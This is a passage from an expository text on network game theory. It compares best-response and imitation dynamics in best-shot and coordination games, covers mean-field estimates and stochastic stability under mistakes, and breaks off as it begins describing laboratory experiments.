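Without ties, no cycle can be longer than two rounds. We can show this by replacing each player with two copies, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds, and linking each copy to the neighbours' copies for the other kind of round. When all players move at once, the odd copies respond to the even copies in one round, and the even copies respond to the odd copies in the next. Copies of the same kind are not linked, so moving them together has the same effect as moving them one at a time. The potential of the doubled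 network therefore rises until no copy changes. After that, each player takes one fixed action in odd rounds and one in even rounds.

Such cycles continue only if all players revise at the same time. If each player instead revises independently with probability 0.1, there is always some chance that players will switch one at a time for long enough to reach an equilibrium, so eventually they do.

### Mixing conformists and nonconformists

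Players may also differ in their thresholds, the number of neighbours it takes to change their minds. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, proved that if all players are coordinators, or all are anti-coordinators, the population still reaches an equilibrium with probability 1. This holds on every network and for every mix of thresholds, even when several players sometimes revise at the same time. In the potential, giving players different costs only changes the amount subtracted for each adopter.

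Ramazi and colleagues conclude that persistent cycles in such populations must come from something else, such as imitation or a mixture of coordinators and anti-coordinators. The smallest mixture has two people, one who wants to dress like the other and one who wants to dress differently. Whatever they wear, one of them wants to change, so this game, known as matching pennies, has no pure equilibrium. It also has no potential function, because a match that benefits one player hurts the other.

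Larger mixtures may or may not have an equilibrium. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five coordinators, who follow the majority of their neighbours, and one anti-coordinator, who does the opposite. The original network has two equilibria. Removing one link between coordinators produces two different ones, and removing a second link leaves none.

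They also prove a sufficient condition for an equilibrium in which all coordinators take action 1. Suppose a coordinator takes action 1 if at least a share r of their neighbours do. The equilibrium exists if at least a share r of each coordinator's neighbours are also coordinators. You can find it by fixing the coordinators on action 1 and letting only the anti-coordinators revise their actions. The anti-coordinators eventually stop switching because their game has a potential, and the coordinators have no reason to switch whatever the anti-coordinators choose.

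An equilibrium may exist but be unreachable from some starting points. In another of Arditti and colleagues' examples, a game with nine coordinators and one anti-coordinator has at least two equilibria, but no order of revisions leads to one if four particular coordinators start on the first action and four particular others on the second. A further condition on the network rules this out. It requires that, for every split of the coordinators between the two actions, at least one coordinator wants to switch even if all the anti-coordinators take that coordinator's current action.

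### How many people contribute

The convergence proof for the best-shot game leaves open which of the many equilibria the population reaches. Cimini estimates the share of contributors with the mean-field approximation. Averaged over the degrees in a large random network with average degree k̄, the probability (1 − ρ)^k that a player has no contributing neighbour is e^(−k̄ρ). If a share q of the players revise per round, the share of contributors changes at the rate

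dρ/dt = q × (e^(−k̄ρ) − ρ)

and settles where ρ = e^(−k̄ρ). With an average degree of 9, this gives 18.7%. The result depends on neither the cost c nor the number of contributors at the start.

An exact calculation is possible when nobody contributes at first and players revise one at a time in random order. Each player's first turn then settles their choice permanently. Players who find no contributing neighbour start contributing and never stop, while the others never start because they always have a contributing neighbour.

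Let s be the share of the population that contributes once a share t of the players have had their first turn. Earlier choices did not depend on the next player's links, because that player was not yet contributing. The next player therefore has no contributing neighbour with probability e^(−k̄s), so

ds/dt = e^(−k̄s), which gives s = ln(1 + k̄t)/k̄

Once everyone has had a turn, t is 1 and the share is ln(1 + k̄)/k̄. With an average degree of 9, this is 25.6%, over a third more than the mean-field estimate.

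The mean-field figure is too low because the approximation does not track who is next to whom. In its steady state, a contributor has an 81% chance of having a contributing neighbour, so contributors keep stopping while others take their place. Cimini notes that the more refined version of the approximation amounts to reshuffling all the links every round. On a fixed network, people start contributing only when none of their neighbours contribute, and they then continue.

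Cimini and colleagues wrote that the simulated share is slightly smaller than the mean-field prediction, but Cimini later wrote of the same simulations that the prediction slightly underestimates the share. The exact result supports the later paper, although it doesn't apply directly to the simulations, which started with half the players contributing and let a tenth revise at once. A count of the equilibria also supports the later paper, since on large random networks with an average degree of 9, the expected number of equilibria peaks at a share of about 24%.

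Both papers find that the share of contributors falls as the average degree rises, because each contributor serves more players. For the same average degree, scale-free networks have more contributors than random ones because more of their players have few neighbours. The share rises further if these players are mostly linked to hubs, who rarely contribute, and falls if they are mostly linked to one another.

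### The average payoff

In an equilibrium of the best-shot game, nobody goes without the benefit, so the average payoff is 1 − cρ. Cimini's mean-field formula gives less:

1 − cρ − ρ(1 − ρ)

The last term, the share of players without the benefit, is about 15% when the average degree is 9, but zero in a true equilibrium. The table compares the two calculations for c = 0.5, using the exact share for a population that starts without contributors.

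| Average degree | Mean-field share | Exact share | Mean-field payoff | Payoff in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.0% | 46.2% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 18.7% | 25.6% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 11.0% | 15.2% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Under imitation, the payoff in all four cases would be 0.

Cimini concludes that if ρ is smaller than c, best responders do better than a population in which everyone contributes. In fact, they do better whenever at least one player doesn't contribute, since 1 − cρ is then larger than 1 − c. With c = 0.1 and an average degree of 9, the mean-field formula gives a payoff of 0.83, less than the 0.9 from universal contribution, but the payoff in equilibrium is about 0.97.

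### The jump in the coordination game

In the coordination game, changing alpha affects best responders only if it changes r, the number of adopting neighbours they need (the smallest whole number above c/alpha). With c = 0.5, they behave the same way for every alpha between 0.1 and 0.125 because r stays at 5, whereas imitators respond to any change in payoffs.

Under the mean-field approximation, the share of adopters, ρ, changes at the rate q × (Q − ρ), where Q is the probability that a player has at least r adopting neighbours. Cimini simplifies the calculation by assuming that everyone adopts if the average player would gain, which gives the same tipping point as for imitators, c/(alpha × k̄). Using the actual spread of degrees on a large random network with an average degree of 9 gives different values.

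| Alpha | Adopting neighbours needed | Tipping point, imitation | Tipping point, best response | Adopters if best responders start above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 7 | 69% | none | adoption always dies out |
| 0.12 | 5 | 46% | 55% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 4 | 37% | 31% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 3 | 28% | 15% | 99% |

The starting share of adopters matters under both rules, but the same share can lead to opposite outcomes. With alpha = 0.12 and half the players adopting at first, the approximation predicts that all players end up adopting under imitation and none do under best response. With alpha = 0.15 and a third adopting at first, the predictions are reversed.

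In Cimini and colleagues' simulations on random networks, the number of adopters under best response again jumped as alpha rose. Just above the jump, the simulations reached many equilibria in which only some players adopted, whereas the only equilibrium that imitation had reached on these networks was the one without adopters. Even at a high alpha, players with fewer than r neighbours do not adopt.

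Best response can lead to lower payoffs than imitation, although Cimini and colleagues suggest that more rational players can reach equilibria with higher payoffs. Suppose alpha is 0.08 and everyone adopts at the start. The average payoff is 0.22, but about 21% of the players have six neighbours or fewer and lose by adopting. If players use best response, these players stop adopting, which leaves others with too few adopting neighbours. On a large random network this continues until nobody adopts and everyone earns 0. Imitators would all keep adopting and earn 0.22 on average.

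On scale-free networks, best response can keep players from copying hubs whose choice doesn't suit them. In simulations on these networks, adoption rose gradually with alpha because players with different degrees need different values of alpha to gain from adopting. Cimini's refined approximation predicts that some players adopt at any positive alpha if the network is large enough. Let Θ again be the probability that a random link leads to an adopter. A player of degree k expects kΘ adopting neighbours, so players with more than c/(alpha × Θ) neighbours adopt. For the simulated type of network, with a smallest degree of 3, c = 0.5 and no limit on the largest degree, this gives Θ = 6 × alpha.

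With alpha = 0.03, for example, Θ is 0.18 and only players with more than about 93 neighbours adopt. They make up 0.6% of the population, but 18% of links lead to them. For imitation at the same alpha, the approximation predicted that everyone on a network of a million players would adopt and that the average payoff would be negative.

### Who contributes and who adopts

Galeotti and colleagues' static theory, in which players know only their own degree, predicts that only players whose degree is below a sharp threshold contribute in the best-shot game. Under best response on a fixed network, low-degree players also tend to be the contributors, but the divide is less strict.

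The exact calculation also gives the share of contributors at each degree. A player of degree k who revises when the share of contributors is s has no contributing neighbour with probability (1 − s)^k. Averaging this over all possible positions in the order gives the figures below. The average degree is again 9, and the static prediction uses c = 0.5.

| Degree | Contributors under best response | Static prediction |
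|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | all |
| 3 | 58% | all |
| 5 | 41% | all |
| 9 | 23% | none |
| 15 | 12% | none |

A player with 15 neighbours contributes if they revise before any neighbour has started contributing. The static game has no order of moves, so players can base their choice only on their degree.

The static prediction also depends on the cost of contributing, because the static threshold reflects a trade-off between that cost and the risk of going without the good. The predicted total share of contributors is between 12% and 21% when c = 0.5, and between 32% and 46% when c = 0.1. Best responders who see their neighbours' actions face no such risk in equilibrium, so they behave the same way at either cost, and 25.6% of them contribute.

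In the simulations, contribution also declined gradually with degree instead of dropping at a sharp threshold. Cimini and colleagues then tried to steer the population into the static equilibrium by fixing players below the threshold as contributors and those above it as non-contributors, and letting only players exactly at the threshold revise. They report in an early version of the paper that this never produced a Nash equilibrium. The players who could revise ended up with nothing to gain by switching, but some of the fixed players would have gained. For example, two linked players of low degree should not both contribute once each can see what the other does.

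In the coordination game, adoption generally rises with degree, as the static theory predicts. The mean-field approximation places a jump at a particular value of alpha. At that value, a sharp threshold describes large networks well, and the total share of adopters on random networks falls within the predicted range. The agreement is poorer at other values of alpha and on scale-free networks.

### Which game depends more on the network

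Bramoullé concludes that the network matters more in anti-coordination games, and Cimini that it matters more in coordination games. Cimini contrasts this with Bramoullé's result, but the two studies compare different outcomes on different sets of networks.

Bramoullé compares the states with the highest potential. In a pairwise coordination game, everyone in that state takes the risk-dominant action, whatever the network. This is the action that pays more against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. In an anti-coordination game, the network can determine who takes which action, and on two-sided networks it does so regardless of the payoffs.

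Cimini compares random and scale-free networks by the share of people who take action 1 after a random start. In the best-shot game, that share is similar on both kinds of network. In the coordination game, the share jumps as alpha increases on random networks but rises gradually on scale-free networks, where some people still take action 1 at a much lower alpha.

Bramoullé's result for coordination requires each player's payoff to be the sum of the payoffs from their links. With a fixed cost c per adopter, the network also affects which outcome has the highest potential. For example, if every player has k neighbors, universal adoption has a higher potential than no adoption only if alpha × k/2 is larger than c.

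Cimini's result for the best-shot game depends on the networks having links placed largely at random. If 101 players start with no contributors and everyone is linked to everyone else, one person ends up contributing. On a star, 100 people do, unless the centre happens to revise first. The outcome of the coordination game also differs greatly between these two networks. With alpha = 0.3, c = 0.5 and half the players adopting at first, everyone ends up adopting on the complete network and nobody does on the star, where the outer players have only one neighbour.

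The games rank differently again on other outcomes. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* compares pairwise coordination and anti-coordination games in which players best respond one at a time. In a line of 50 people, one version of the coordination game has two equilibria, while the matching anti-coordination game has 1,221,537. In this anti-coordination game, a player prefers action A only if neither neighbour takes it, which is the best-shot rule.

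*Behavioral alignment in social networks* also reports that adding a random link to a settled population usually makes more people switch in the anti-coordination game than in the coordination game. By this measure, the anti-coordination game is more sensitive to the network. But settling time was more closely tied to the network in the coordination game. Across 20 real social networks of people or animals, the coordination game took longer to settle when members were more links apart on average (a correlation of 0.87). The anti-coordination game settled faster when members were farther apart, but the correlation was weaker (−0.48).

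The pattern of adoption can depend on the network even when the potential favours a uniform state. In *Network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2017) simulated best response in coordination games whose two players have different payoffs. Random networks mostly ended with everyone taking the same action. Networks with tightly knit groups more often ended with agreement within each group but different actions across groups.

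So neither game depends more on the network in general. Bramoullé's comparison concerns which equilibrium rare mistakes favour, while Cimini's concerns how many people act after a random start on a large, irregular network.

### When effort can vary

So far each player has had only two actions. People who heat a flat or look after a garden can also choose how much to do, and their neighbours benefit from whatever they do. In a standard model, player i chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and the best response is

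xᵢ = max(0, 1 − δ × the sum of the neighbours' efforts)

The number δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's effort replaces one's own. A potential exists here too, and best response can again lead to an equilibrium.

Whether there is only one equilibrium depends on the lowest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. This matrix has a row and a column for every player, with a 1 where two players are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues describe how strongly the links amplify different patterns of effort, and the lowest one, λ_min, corresponds to the pattern in which some players do more while their neighbours do less. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours proved in 2014 that the equilibrium is unique if δ is smaller than 1/|λ_min|. Above that value, there is an equilibrium in which at least one player makes no effort.

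For the five friends, λ_min is −√6, so the equilibrium is unique if δ is below 0.41. With δ = 0.25, Ann and Eve each make an effort of 0.4 and the other three make 0.8. Once δ reaches a third, Ann and Eve can make no effort and rely entirely on their three friends. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, since on this network a second equilibrium, in which Ann and Eve make the full effort and the others make none, appears only when δ reaches 0.5. The two equilibria then have the same active players as those of the best-shot game.

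In the best-shot game, play settles after at most two switches per player. With continuous effort, players may keep making ever smaller adjustments. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, studied how long play takes to converge when one random player revises at a time. An equilibrium is stable if δ is smaller than 1/|λ_min|, where λ_min is calculated only for the network among the players who make an effort. Near a stable equilibrium, play converges exponentially, but the rate approaches zero as δ approaches this limit.

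With two neighbours, the remaining error is multiplied by δ each time they take turns to revise. If a player revises once per round on average, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after about seven rounds when δ = 0.5, and after about 460 rounds when δ = 0.99.

A population can also approach one state for a long time and then move to another, as in Misiak and Dziubiński's example of five people in a line with δ = 0.99. The pair at each end may share the effort while the middle player makes none. As each pair slowly settles towards an effort of about 0.503 per person, the middle player's two neighbours together provide slightly too little, so the middle player starts making an effort. The population then moves to an equilibrium in which the first, third and fifth players make the full effort and the others make none. Misiak and Dziubiński call such a change a reshuffle.

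Eigenvalues alone don't predict the speed. A star of five players has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus one isolated player, but near δ = 0.5, where the equilibrium may stop being unique, play slows sharply on the ring and not on the star. The star's outer players can provide all the effort while the centre provides none. Since they are not linked to one another, each reaches full effort in a single revision.

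## How mistakes select among the outcomes in the long run

Best responders who revise one at a time always reach an equilibrium, but which one depends on the starting state and the order of revisions. People also make occasional mistakes, such as when a car won't start or someone forgets that a friend has offered a lift. If mistakes keep happening, some combination of them eventually moves the population from its equilibrium to another. In the long run the starting state stops mattering, and the population spends most of its time in the equilibria that are easy to reach and hard to leave.

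### Two broken cars or three

Suppose each player best responds but makes a mistake with a small probability ε. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not approach zero as ε does. Finding these states mostly requires counting the mistakes needed to move from one state to another. A change that requires two mistakes at once has a probability of order ε², and one that requires three has a probability of order ε³. As ε shrinks, the second probability becomes negligible relative to the first.

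Boncinelli and Pin apply this to the five commuters. If Ann and Eve are the drivers and Ann's car breaks down, she has to wait for the repair, because her friends Bob, Cindy and Dan weren't planning to drive. They can still ride with Eve, so nobody else changes plans. Bob, Cindy and Dan take their own cars only if Eve's car breaks down too, and Ann and Eve then have no reason to drive again. If Bob, Cindy and Dan are the drivers, all three cars have to fail before Ann and Eve need theirs.

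If each car in use fails on a given day with probability 0.01, two particular cars fail together about once in 10,000 days, and three about once in a million. Suppose two failures move the group to the equilibrium where three people drive, and three failures move it back. Then three people drive about 99% of the time. This share approaches 100% as the cars become more reliable, so only this equilibrium is stochastically stable, even though it is the worse one for the group.

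The long run can be very long. A million days is more than 2,700 years, and even the first switch takes about 27 years on average.

### Why the most contributors win

Boncinelli and Pin prove that the same thing happens on every network. If the only possible mistake is that a contributor fails to contribute, the stochastically stable states are exactly the equilibria with the most contributors. They call this result "non-trivial" in the published version of their paper, *Stochastic stability in best shot network games* (2012).

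The number of mistakes needed to get from an equilibrium X to another equilibrium Y is the number of players who contribute in X but not in Y. Each of these players has to stop by a separate mistake. They would stop as a best response only if a neighbour started contributing, and no neighbour starts while they contribute, either as a best response or by mistake. These mistakes are also enough. Once they have all happened, the players who contribute only in Y have no contributing neighbours left, so they start contributing.

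If X has more contributors than Y, moving from X to Y takes more mistakes than moving back. The difference equals the number of extra contributors in X, because players who contribute in both equilibria never have to change. For example, going from eight contributors to four always takes four more mistakes than going from four to eight.

With more than two equilibria, the population may pass through others on the way from one to another. To account for these indirect routes, a tree for an equilibrium X has one arrow from every other equilibrium, drawn so that following the arrows always leads to X. Each tree requires some number of mistakes to follow every arrow once. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if it has a tree that requires the fewest mistakes among all trees for all equilibria.

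Now take the tree for X with the lowest total resistance, and suppose that Y has more contributors than X. Reversing the arrows on the path from Y to X produces a tree for Y. Each reversal changes the resistance by the difference in contributors between the two ends of the arrow. Along the path, these changes add up to the difference in contributors between X and Y, so the new tree's total resistance is lower by the number of extra contributors in Y. X therefore cannot be stochastically stable.

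On the 20-player network with 132 equilibria, mistakes in which contributors fail to contribute select the single equilibrium with eight contributors, which has the lowest total payoff. On a star with ten outer players, one such failure by the centre can move the population to the equilibrium in which all ten outer players contribute, but moving it back takes ten simultaneous failures.

### Contributing by mistake

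The result changes if the only possible mistake is to contribute when there is no need. Suppose Ann and Eve are driving, and Bob forgets about his lift and takes his car. Ann and Eve can now both ride with Bob, so they may stop driving before he notices. That leaves Cindy and Dan without a lift, so they start driving. One mistake has moved the group to the other equilibrium, and one mistake by Ann or Eve can move it back.

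A chain of single mistakes can always move the population from one equilibrium to another, though on larger networks one mistake may not be enough. Each step begins when a player who contributes in the target equilibrium but not in the current one contributes by mistake. Any neighbours who were contributing stop, and their other neighbours may start if they are left without a contributor next to them. Boncinelli and Pin show that nobody more than two links away from the first player changes, so the population soon settles at a new equilibrium. None of the first player's neighbours contributes in the target, so that player can keep contributing for the rest of the chain, and each step adds at least one such player.

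Every arrow in a tree requires at least one mistake, and a series of single mistakes can now lead from any equilibrium to any other. Each equilibrium therefore has a tree in which every arrow requires exactly one mistake. These trees all have the same total number of mistakes, so every equilibrium is stochastically stable and counting mistakes no longer narrows down the outcome.

If both mistakes can happen, their relative likelihood matters. Let contributors stop by mistake with probability ε and non-contributors start by mistake with probability ε^m, so that a higher m makes mistaken contributions rarer. Boncinelli and Pin prove that every equilibrium is stochastically stable if m is at most 1. If m is at least the largest degree in the network, only the equilibria with the most contributors are stochastically stable. Between these values, which equilibria are stable depends on the network.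 For the five commuters, the change happens at m = 2, because replacing two drivers takes either two breakdowns or one mistaken drive.

One way to choose m is to assume that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it loses. A contributor who wrongly stops loses 1 − c, and a non-contributor who wrongly starts loses c, so m equals c/(1 − c). All equilibria are then stochastically stable if c is at most 1/2. For the five commuters, the equilibrium with three drivers becomes the only stochastically stable one when c is above 2/3, so the group ends up with the extra driver when driving is most expensive.

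Economists have often seen this sensitivity as a weakness of the method. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that suitable assumptions about mistakes can select almost any equilibrium. Boncinelli and Pin consider the sensitivity an advantage, because the model can be adapted to the situation. Among commuters, for example, failing to contribute should be the more common mistake, because giving a lift requires a working car while accepting one requires very little. This defence is reasonable when we know which mistakes people make, but the best-shot game alone does not predict a long-run outcome.

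### Costly mistakes in the coordination game

In coordination games, players usually choose between an action that has a high payoff if others take it too and one that is safer. Suppose colleagues choose between a new program and an old one. Each earns the following from every colleague they work with.

| | Colleague uses the new program | Colleague uses the old program |
|---|---|---|
| Use the new program | 1 | 0 |
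| Use the old program | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Everyone would be better off if they all used the new program. But with a colleague who is equally likely to use either program, the old one gives an average payoff of 0.6 and the new one 0.5, so the old program is the risk-dominant action.

In log-linear choice, a standard model of mistakes, one random player revises at a time and chooses the old program with probability

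e^(β × payoff from old) / (e^(β × payoff from old) + e^(β × payoff from new))

The number β (beta) measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach best response. With β = 5, players make a mistake about 8% of the time if it lowers their payoff by 0.5, but less than 1% of the time if it lowers their payoff by 1.

In this game, the potential function changes by exactly as much as the payoff of the player who switches. Under this rule, if two states differ in one player's action, the probability of moving from the first to the second is e^(β × (the second state's potential minus the first's)) times the probability of moving back. Suppose the population is in each state with a probability proportional to e^(β × potential). Moves in the two directions between any two states are then equally frequent, so these probabilities stay the same.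 They are the shares of time the population spends in each state in the long run, and as β grows, it spends nearly all its time in the states with the highest potential.

Finding those states takes one line. Call the risk-dominant action A and the other action B. Let a be the gain from choosing A rather than B next to an A-player, and b the gain from choosing B rather than A next to a B-player. Here a is 0.7 and b is 0.5. The potential is

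a × n(AA) + b × n(BB) ≤ a × (n(AA) + n(BB)) ≤ a × the number of links

where n(AA) and n(BB) count the links between players who take the same action. Both sides are equal only if every link joins two A-players. As Bramoullé notes, this holds on any network whose players all have neighbours. Everyone therefore ends up with the old program, whoever works with whom. If the five friends played this game with β = 5, they would spend about 400 times as long all using the old program as all using the new one.

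The argument does not cover the file-sharing game, where an adopter incurs the cost c only once. If every player has k neighbours, log-linear choice favours universal adoption in this game only when alpha × k/2 is larger than c. As with risk dominance, this condition means that adopting would be worthwhile if half of one's neighbours adopted.

### When all mistakes are equally likely

If all mistakes are equally likely, the network can affect which convention is stable. On a star, a single mistake by the centre can change everyone's program, because the outer players have nobody else to match. This can happen in either direction, so both conventions are stochastically stable. Under log-linear choice, mistakes that lose less payoff are more common. With ten outer players, the centre loses 7 by wrongly leaving the old program and only 5 by wrongly leaving the new one, so it is more likely to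 leave the new one by mistake.

On many other networks, equally likely mistakes still favour the risk-dominant action. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, surveys these results and explains them by counting the mistakes needed to move from one outcome to the other. A player prefers the old program if more than 5/12 of their colleagues use it. Among 101 people who all work with one another, 42 mistakes are enough to switch everyone from the new program to the old one, while the reverse switch takes 59.

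But this could take practically forever. If each person errs with probability 0.01, the chance that 42 err in the same round is below 1 in 10^50. Weidenholzer lists the waiting time's dependence on population size among the main drawbacks of models in which everyone interacts with everyone else.

On a ring, where each person works only with the people on either side, the change is much faster. If two neighbours switch to the old program by mistake, each has one colleague who uses it, which is enough for them to keep it. The people next to them also have one colleague using it, so they switch too, and the old program spreads around the ring. With 101 people and the same error rate, some pair of neighbours makes this mistake about once in 100 rounds. By contrast, a group of people using the new program in a ring of people using the old one shrinks from both ends.

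### Dividing a network

For anti-coordination games, log-linear choice again leads in the long run to the states with the highest potential, but these now depend on the network. In the nonconformist example, if the gain from being different is the same for both styles, the highest-potential states are those with the most links between formal and casual dressers.

Computer scientists call this problem MAX CUT. The goal is to divide the members of a network into two groups in a way that cuts as many links as possible. For the five friends, putting Ann and Eve in one group and the other three in the second cuts all six links. Among four people who all know one another, the best division is two and two, which cuts four of the six links. Bramoullé calls the smallest possible number of uncut links the "frustration" of the network. Frustration is zero on two-sided networks and, for a given number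 of people, largest when everyone is linked to everyone else.

MAX CUT is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every network and no simple formula for the long-run outcome. There are fast methods for networks that can be drawn without crossing links, and good approximate methods for the rest. If one style gives a higher payoff than the other, uncut links count differently depending on which style the two linked players share, and Bramoullé expects that problem to be just as hard.

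One general prediction still holds. If the gain from dressing formally rises, the number of links between two formal dressers in the selected states does not fall, and the number between two casual dressers does not rise. The number of formal dressers can still rise or fall.

The relative likelihood of different mistakes matters here too. Bramoullé gives an example with 13 people, where a central person knows three others, each of whom knows three more. In the states with the highest potential, everyone differs from everyone they know. Suppose one of the middle three switches by mistake to the central person's style, and their three outer acquaintances then switch in response. The result is another equilibrium, which one mistake by the same person can undo. If all mistakes are equally likely, this equilibrium is also stochastically stable. But the first mistake leaves that person with four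 fewer acquaintances who differ from them, while the mistake that undoes it leaves them with only two fewer. Log-linear choice makes mistakes with larger losses less likely, so under it this equilibrium is not stochastically stable.

### Imitators who make mistakes

If imitators in the best-shot game rarely take the other action by accident, the only stochastically stable state on a connected network is the one in which nobody contributes. A single accident is enough to end universal contribution, but once nobody contributes, all the players would have to start contributing by accident at the same time to restore it.

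In coordination games, however, imitators can reach the better convention where best responders end up with the safer one. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) studies players who meet one random partner each round and adopt the action that earned more on average. As mistakes become rare, the population settles relatively fast on the efficient equilibrium, which gives everyone the highest payoff.

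Weidenholzer explains the idea with a simpler rule, under which players copy whoever earned the most. Suppose 100 people all use the old program and two switch to the new one by mistake. If these two meet, they earn 1 each, more than anyone else, and everyone may copy them. Two mistakes can therefore be enough to leave the old program. Once the new program is established, leaving it takes at least 50 mistakes, because with fewer, at least two of its users must still meet.

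This result requires random meetings. If everyone worked with everyone else in each round, the two new users would earn only about 0.01 on average, while the others would earn about 0.7. Kandori, Mailath and Rob found in 1993 that imitators end up with the risk-dominant action in a model where everyone meets everyone else.

On fixed networks, the outcome depends on how far people can see. Weidenholzer describes work with Carlos Alós-Ferrer on a ring where each person copies the highest earner among themselves and their partners. With one partner on each side, the old program prevails. Two neighbouring old users in a ring of new ones earn 1.2 each and see nobody who earns more, so they keep the old program, and each further mistake at the edge of their group can make it longer. Two new users in a ring of old ones earn only 1 each and switch back. New users need a group of three to last, because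 the one in the middle then earns 2.

When each person has two partners on each side, the new program prevails in the long run if the ring has more than 16 members. In a group of four new users, the inner two earn 3, while an old user surrounded by old users earns only 2.8. The old users at the edge see this and copy them, so the group grows. Four mistakes are enough to start this spread, but reversing it takes at least one mistake in every such group of four around the ring.

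It helps even more if people can see beyond their own partners. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and Efficiency*, show that the efficient action can then spread from a small group to everyone on any network where interactions are sufficiently local. In the earlier ring with one partner on each side, suppose each person can see the two nearest people in both directions. If three neighbours use the new program, the middle one earns 2, the highest payoff possible. The old users next to the group don't play with this person, but they can see and copy them.

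Weidenholzer gives a sufficient condition for the efficient convention to win in the long run: the network contains more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than the smallest neighbourhood has members. A neighbourhood consists of a player and all their partners. The efficient action starts to spread once everyone in the smallest neighbourhood plays it, while stopping it requires at least one mistake in every neighbourhood. On the ring, where a neighbourhood has three members, ten people are enough.

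These results apply to people who copy the highest earner. *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2010) also covers proportional imitation, in a game where each person's payoff is the lowest effort among themselves and their partners, minus a fraction of their own effort. Suppose effort ranges from 1 to 7 and the fraction is one half. If everyone chooses 7, everyone earns 3.5. If one person drops to 1, that person earns 0.5 and their partners earn −2.5, so the partners may copy that person.

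If people see only their partners, they therefore end up at the lowest effort on every network. Best responders who make mistakes also end up at the lowest effort. If information sometimes reaches people from further away, they can copy successful groups elsewhere. They then end up at the highest effort, provided the network has enough non-overlapping neighbourhoods. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer suggest that an employee-of-the-month award or gossip in the coffee room could spread such information in a company.

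### A million simulated rings

The theorems apply when mistakes are vanishingly rare. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran about 1.12 million simulations of 200,000 rounds each, with error rates between 1% and 10%. They used the payoffs in the table of the two programs, placed 20 to 60 players on a ring, and had them copy whoever had the highest average payoff per partner. The figures below show the efficient action's share of the cases in which everyone took the same action.

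| | Players see beyond their possible partners | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| All simulations | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| Players meet all possible partners in every round | 63.9% | 26.4% |
| Players meet a random selection of them | 85.5% | 51.7% |

The share was 99.2% when players saw beyond their partners and the ring was large enough for the theorem to apply, and 51.1% otherwise. More partners and more frequent meetings reduced coordination on the efficient action. This is compatible with the result that two partners on each side are better than one, because that result applies only to rings of more than 4k² people, where k is the number of partners on each side. With four on each side, the ring must have more than 64 people, and the simulated rings had at most 60.

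The starting state also affected the outcome, although in theory it should not. The efficient share was 74.0% when most players started with the efficient action and 37.1% when most started with the other. For many of these populations, 200,000 rounds were too few to remove the influence of the starting state. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the effects of seeing further and meeting less often remained after they accounted for the starting mix.

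### When mistakes are frequent

Mistakes can also be common enough to change the outcome directly. Cimini studies proportional imitators who copy a neighbour who did no better than themselves with probability ε. In the best-shot game, a contributor who looks at a non-contributor still stops with probability c, but a non-contributor who looks at a contributor now starts with probability ε. Under the mean-field approximation, the share of contributors changes at the rate

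dρ/dt = −q (c − ε) ρ (1 − ρ)

If ε is smaller than c, contribution still dies out, but more slowly. If the two are equal, the share of contributors stays constant, and if ε is larger than c, everyone ends up contributing. With c = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and a tenth of the players revising per round, the share rises from 50% to 99% in about 920 rounds.

Universal contribution is not an equilibrium either. It arises because ε is fixed, while the probability of copying a better earner depends on the payoff difference. When the cost of contributing is low, players are therefore more likely to copy someone who earned slightly less than someone who earned slightly more. These errors can't restart contribution once it has disappeared, because even a mistaken imitator needs a contributor to copy.

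In the coordination game, the same errors can keep adoption near the tipping point, which is normally unstable. Slightly above it, adopters earn so little that few people copy them on purpose, while some adopters copy non-adopters by mistake. Slightly below it, the reverse happens. For example, with alpha = 0.12, c = 0.5, an average degree of 9 and a largest degree of 20, the tipping point is about 46%. With ε = 0.05, any population that starts with between 35% and 57% adopters moves towards it.

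Best responders who err choose the worse action with probability ε. In the best-shot game on a large random network, Cimini's approximation has the share of contributors settle where

ρ = ε + (1 − 2ε) × e^(−k̄ρ)

| Average degree | No errors | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.5% |
| 20 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 10.0% |

When the degree is very high, the share of contributors equals the error rate. Someone with hundreds of neighbours can count on a few of them contributing by mistake, so contributing is never the best response, and only people who err contribute. For lower degrees, the figures are rough because the approximation was already too low without errors.

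In the coordination game, errors have a simpler effect on best responders. Well below the tipping point, the share of adopters settles near ε instead of zero, and well above it, the share settles near 1 − ε instead of one.

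## What people do in experiments on networks

In a simulation, players follow whatever rule the researcher chooses, so to find out what people do, researchers pay volunteers to play in a laboratory or online. Each volunteer controls one position in a network, picks an action and earns money that depends on the neighbours' choices. The results fit best response much better than imitation, although participants often could not see what their neighbours earned.

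### Both games in groups of five

In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) ran both games with 240 students at the University of Innsbruck. In the best-shot game, a player earned 100 points if they or a neighbour contributed, and contributing cost 50 points, so c was 0.5. In the coordination game, a non-adopter earned 50 points and an adopter earned 33.33 points for each adopting neighbour. As with the file-sharing program, a player needed at least two adopting neighbours to earn more by adopting.

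The students played in groups of five on three small networks:

- On the line, A, B, C, D and E stood in a row, each with a link to the next person.
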